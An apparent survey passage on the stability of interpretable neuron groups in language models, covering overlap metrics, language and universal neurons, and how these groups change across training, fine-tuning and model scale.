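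Even where the effect is real, an entity cell affects many facts about its entity at once. This fits a neuron that detects the entity and gives later layers access to the facts the model stores about it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* calls these neurons "access points". On this reading, losing one would block access to those facts without erasing them.

Neither layers nor neurons have been shown to be separable stores of individual facts. Feed-forward layers seem to add knowledge about a subject as the model processes its name, rather than only passing information along. The weights that do this probably serve many facts at once, and a single fact may depend on different neurons when the wording changes. A group of neurons would be a convincing counterexample if replacing their activations with ordinary values erased one fact in every wording but left other facts about the same subject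 intact, and if later attempts to recover the erased fact failed.

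## Whether the groups persist when data, method, training or model changes

The neurons that seem to hold a fact often change when the question is reworded. Other groups might also change with a different sample of text, selection method, checkpoint or training run. How much this matters depends on whether the groups' function and pattern of overlap change too. Two sets of French neurons could have few members in common, yet removing either set could damage the model's French equally. Two models could have no matching neurons, yet in both, Chinese and Japanese could share more neurons than Chinese and French do. A recurring function or pattern of overlap is therefore not evidence that the same neurons recur.

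### Measuring stability

For two selected sets of neurons, $A$ and $B$, the usual measure is the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose two methods each select 100 of a model's 10,000 neurons and agree on 50. Together they select 150 different neurons, so the index is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random sets of 100 would share one neuron on average, for an index of about 0.005. But if each method selected half of the model's neurons, two random sets of that size would share about 2,500, and the index would be about 0.33 by chance.

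The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions by looking at pairs of neurons. Suppose one clustering divides eight neurons into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and another divides them into {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8}. Each clustering puts 12 of the 28 possible pairs together, and 6 pairs are together in both. Chance would give 12 × 12/28, or about 5.14, so the index is

$$\frac{6-5.14}{12-5.14}\approx 0.13$$

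Each group kept three of its four members, but that is hardly better than chance for groups this small. About half of all random divisions into two groups of four would match the first clustering at least as well.

For scores, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the change in the rank of item $i$ and there are $n$ items without ties, it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

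If four experts rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on some function at one checkpoint and 2, 1, 3, 4 at the next, the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation between unrelated rankings averages zero, but with only four experts, one random ranking in six reaches at least 0.8.

A neuron keeps its position throughout training and fine-tuning, so an experimenter can compare neuron 17 at two checkpoints directly. In separately trained models, neurons that respond to the same inputs can be in different positions, so researchers run both models on the same text and pair each neuron with the one in the other model whose activations correlate with it most. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will have some correlation by chance, so this step needs a baseline too.

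### Other texts, methods and cutoffs

Few studies directly compare selected sets of neurons. Most select neurons once and then ablate them on new text, which tests whether the effect carries over but not whether a second selection would find the same neurons.

Results on language neurons give a rough idea of how much the choice of text affects which neurons are selected. On average, fewer than half of the neurons that Namazifard and Galke selected on cultural texts were also among the language neurons they selected on Wikipedia. Verma and colleagues found much less agreement after changing a language's script than after shuffling its words. Both studies compared texts that were deliberately different. Comparing the neurons selected on two ordinary samples of Wikipedia would give a baseline.

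The choice of method can matter at least as much. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods mostly selected different neurons for the same task. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applies three methods to Llama 3.1 8B with the same seven languages. LAPE selected 4,587 single-language neurons, a variant that favours neurons with high firing rates selected 1,814, and the paper's own method, which compares full distributions of activations, selected 2,972. Even if the smallest set lay entirely inside the largest, their Jaccard index would be only 0.40. The highest possible index can be even lower for neurons for several languages, as the last column shows.

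| Languages that share the neurons | LAPE variant | Full distributions | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese | 407 | 232 | 0.57 |
| French, Spanish | 467 | 129 | 0.28 |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese | 268 | 26 | 0.10 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese | 187 | 78 | 0.42 |

Some of this may come from different cutoffs. If one study keeps the top 1% of neurons by some score and another keeps the top 2%, the index is 0.5 even though both rank the neurons identically.

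However, cutoffs are unlikely to explain the results for English. Replacing the activations of the English neurons found by LAPE or its variant with their averages on other languages did no measurable damage. Doing the same to the English neurons found using the full distributions raised the negative log-likelihood of English by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia and 1.87 nats on a second test corpus. LAPE and its variant presumably missed most of the neurons responsible, some of which have negative activations on English.

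For Chinese, the result depends on whether a neuron may belong to more than one language. The new method assigned 93% of its Chinese neurons to groups that include other languages. Intervening on the neurons it assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect (0.01 nats on Wikipedia), while intervening on the group for Chinese and Japanese did 1.24 nats of damage to Chinese and 0.92 to Japanese.

Smaller changes to the method had less effect. Three other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape identified nearly the same neurons, while two measures that depend on the scale of the activations identified different ones.

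Which languages share neurons seems more stable than which neurons belong to each group. Chinese and Japanese shared many neurons in Tang and colleagues' study of Llama 2. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) finds the same in SeaLLMs3 7B, along with sharing between Indonesian and Malay and among French, Italian and Portuguese. The amount of sharing still depended on the method, and was lower with LAPE than with the baseline. Kinds of reasoning also show a consistent pattern, with Han and colleagues finding more overlap within domains than between them in all six of their models.

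### During pretraining

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a T5 and a Switch Transformer from scratch to find out when experts acquire their functions. At each saved checkpoint, they scored every neuron on their 576 sub-functions (a smaller set for the Switch Transformer) and gave each expert the average score of its neurons. They calculated the rank correlation of these scores between neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts and about 75% for individual neurons. They conclude that a model first learns a coarse modular structure and then the function of each neuron.

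Zhang and colleagues found that experts settled notably faster than random groups of neurons, so their early stability isn't just an effect of averaging. An average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron does, but averaging over random groups also shrinks the differences between the groups. Suppose neurons differ from one another by about 0.10 in a lasting way, and each fluctuates independently by about 0.05 between checkpoints. In random groups of 100, both figures shrink tenfold, so the ranking of the groups is no steadier than the ranking of the neurons. If each group instead contains neurons with similar lasting scores, the differences between groups stay large while the fluctuations shrink. In practice, neurons don't fluctuate independently, so the control has to use real random groups.

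It is less clear whether the groups themselves existed so early. The researchers grouped T5's neurons into experts by co-activation at the last checkpoint, then applied that partition to all the earlier ones. The result shows that neurons that end up together already had related functions early in training, but clustering an early checkpoint might have produced different groups. Comparing the partitions from different checkpoints with an adjusted Rand index could test this. The Switch Transformer avoids this problem because its architecture fixes the experts from the start, and its expert scores also settled at around 15% of training. The share of its experts that counted as functional took longer to settle than T5's, with large fluctuations around step 20,000.

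A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints also allows the ranking to change gradually. If each interval changed the ranking slightly and independently of the others, the correlation across ten intervals would be about $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. An expert that is best at some function after 15% of training may therefore not be the best at the end.

Neurons for concepts can change what they do during pretraining. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied checkpoints of BLOOM-560M using 200 word senses, such as "earthquake". They took English sentences with and without each sense, translated them into the model's other languages, and selected the 500 neurons whose activations best predicted the sense in each language.

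At step 1,000, the neurons' scores for the same sense were only weakly related across languages. By step 400,000, pairs of languages shared an average of about 83 of their 500 neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.09), compared with two or three for random sets. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Names and numbers that stay the same in translation might explain some of the overlap, but they were in the sentences at the early checkpoints too.

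The researchers then fixed the neurons for a sense at their median values and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, fixing the "earthquake" neurons selected on Spanish text made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, fixing neurons selected in the same way still produced text about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The model may default to English, the most common language in BLOOM's training data, when nothing else determines the language.

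### After fine-tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, seems to change which neurons are selected for a task more than which layers they are in. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), only 12% to 29% of the 200 neurons selected for recalling capital cities or for subject–verb agreement were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, but the selected neurons stayed concentrated in similar layers. Some of this difference could be noise in the selection. If two selections from the base model, made with different prompts, also shared only 30% of their neurons, tuning might have changed very little.

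Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, selected the neurons that fired most often on each of 1,200 instructions, including requests for code, summaries and mathematics. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and other models, and found that the distribution of these neurons over the layers stayed largely the same. This is a weak form of stability, because the distribution would not change even if tuning replaced all the selected neurons in a layer with an equal number of others from that layer.

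The text used for the comparison also affects whether tuning appears to have changed a model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares whole layers in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. Corresponding layers gave similar activations at every depth on ordinary web text, but the later layers differed on instructions. Checking language neurons only on Wikipedia could therefore miss changes that appear when the model answers a request.

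Tuning may also make groups less separate. According to *Sharing Matters* (2024), the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ appears to have a higher proportion of neurons than its base model, BLOOM, that are active in all ten languages tested. Much more training can produce specialisation where there was none, as it did among LLaMA-MoE's random experts.

A more direct test of persistence would select a group of neurons in the base model, ablate those same neurons in both the base and tuned models, and compare the damage matrices. If the damage is similar, the group has kept its function, even if a new selection in the tuned model would rank other neurons higher.

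### New training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur when only the random seed changes. They used five GPT-2 models of the same size, trained on the same data, and computed the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between every neuron $i$ in one model and every neuron $j$ in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens. Their score for neuron $i$ is the excess correlation, averaged over the other models $m$:

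$$\frac14\sum_m\left(\max_j\rho_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}\right)$$

The baseline $\bar\rho_{ij}$ measures how well neuron $i$ matches random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other model. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, so if they match neuron $i$ just as well as the individual neurons do, neuron $i$ has no real counterpart among those neurons. If the best matches average 0.80 for individual neurons and 0.25 for mixtures, the excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary.

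In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Many of the universal neurons respond to one word or to words that start with a particular letter. Others respond to a token's position, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.

The models may share more functions than these low percentages suggest. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to a single feature, and the closest neuron in another model responds equally strongly to that feature and nine unrelated ones. Their correlation will be only about 0.32, even though both models represent the feature. Larger patterns can also recur. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote particular tokens became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumbered them near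 the end.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% at step 100,000 to 5.7% at step 300,000. This share depends heavily on the cutoff used, and its final value was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. The set of universal neurons was fairly stable. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers over 90% were.

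Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the other neurons had a minimal effect. This would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is difficult to believe, so the control may have zeroed far fewer. Either way, the experiment measures general importance and doesn't test whether any of these neurons serve a separable function.

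### Larger models and other model families

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that universal neurons become rarer in larger models, but the models they studied were too small to settle the question. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared base models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Because the families split text into tokens differently, Dravid and colleagues averaged activations over stretches of text that began and ended at token boundaries in both models. If one model reads "unhappy" as a single token and the other as "un" and "happy", they average the second model's two activations.

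They count two neurons as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart anywhere in the other model. This rule has no minimum correlation, so their counts aren't comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' percentages. Chance matches were rare, however. When they shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' text no longer lined up, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and this number didn't consistently grow with model size. Untrained models also had few matches.

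The number of shared neurons grew with the total number of neurons $N$ as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about 3 to 5 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. Looser matching rules, which allowed a match among each neuron's several closest counterparts, gave similar exponents. This is evidence against the possibility that the original rule missed more neurons in larger models because those models had more near-copies with the same closest counterpart.

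Dravid and colleagues explain the growth by competition for neurons. They rank the features a model could represent by importance, and assume that the importance $w_r$ of feature $r$ falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Let $s_r$ measure how far the best neuron for feature $r$ is free of other features. The model then chooses the values of $s_r$ to maximise

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

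where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. The solution is $s_r=(r_0/r)^{\beta}-1$ up to a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for less important features, which remain mixed together. For large models, $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features clean enough to match across models.

With $\beta=2$, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the cutoff, so a feature at half the old cutoff goes from $s_r=2^2-1=3$ to $s_r=4^2-1=15$. Larger models should therefore have more shared neurons, and each should be cleaner, while the other neurons remain mixed. The exponents alone can't test this explanation, because $\beta$ was not measured independently and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of $\beta$. A better test is whether the shared neurons are cleaner in larger models.

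The results fit that prediction. In Pythia, the output vectors of shared neurons pointed more strongly towards a few tokens in larger models, while the average for the other neurons stayed near zero. The texts that activated the shared neurons also included more code and mathematics and less ordinary prose in larger models, although every Pythia model had trained on the same mixture of data.

One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. A neuron without a match that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 for random selection. These are single, chosen examples of each kind. Dravid and colleagues also used the shared neuron to filter training data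 instead of ablating it, so the result shows that the neuron is selective for JavaScript but not that the model needs it.

These results don't show that groups recur across models, because Gurnee and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues both matched neurons one at a time. Every neuron in a French group could have a counterpart in another model without those counterparts forming a group there. Most neurons have no close counterpart, so an experimenter usually couldn't match a whole group neuron by neuron. It would be more practical to select a group for the same function in each model and check whether removing it causes the same pattern of damage.
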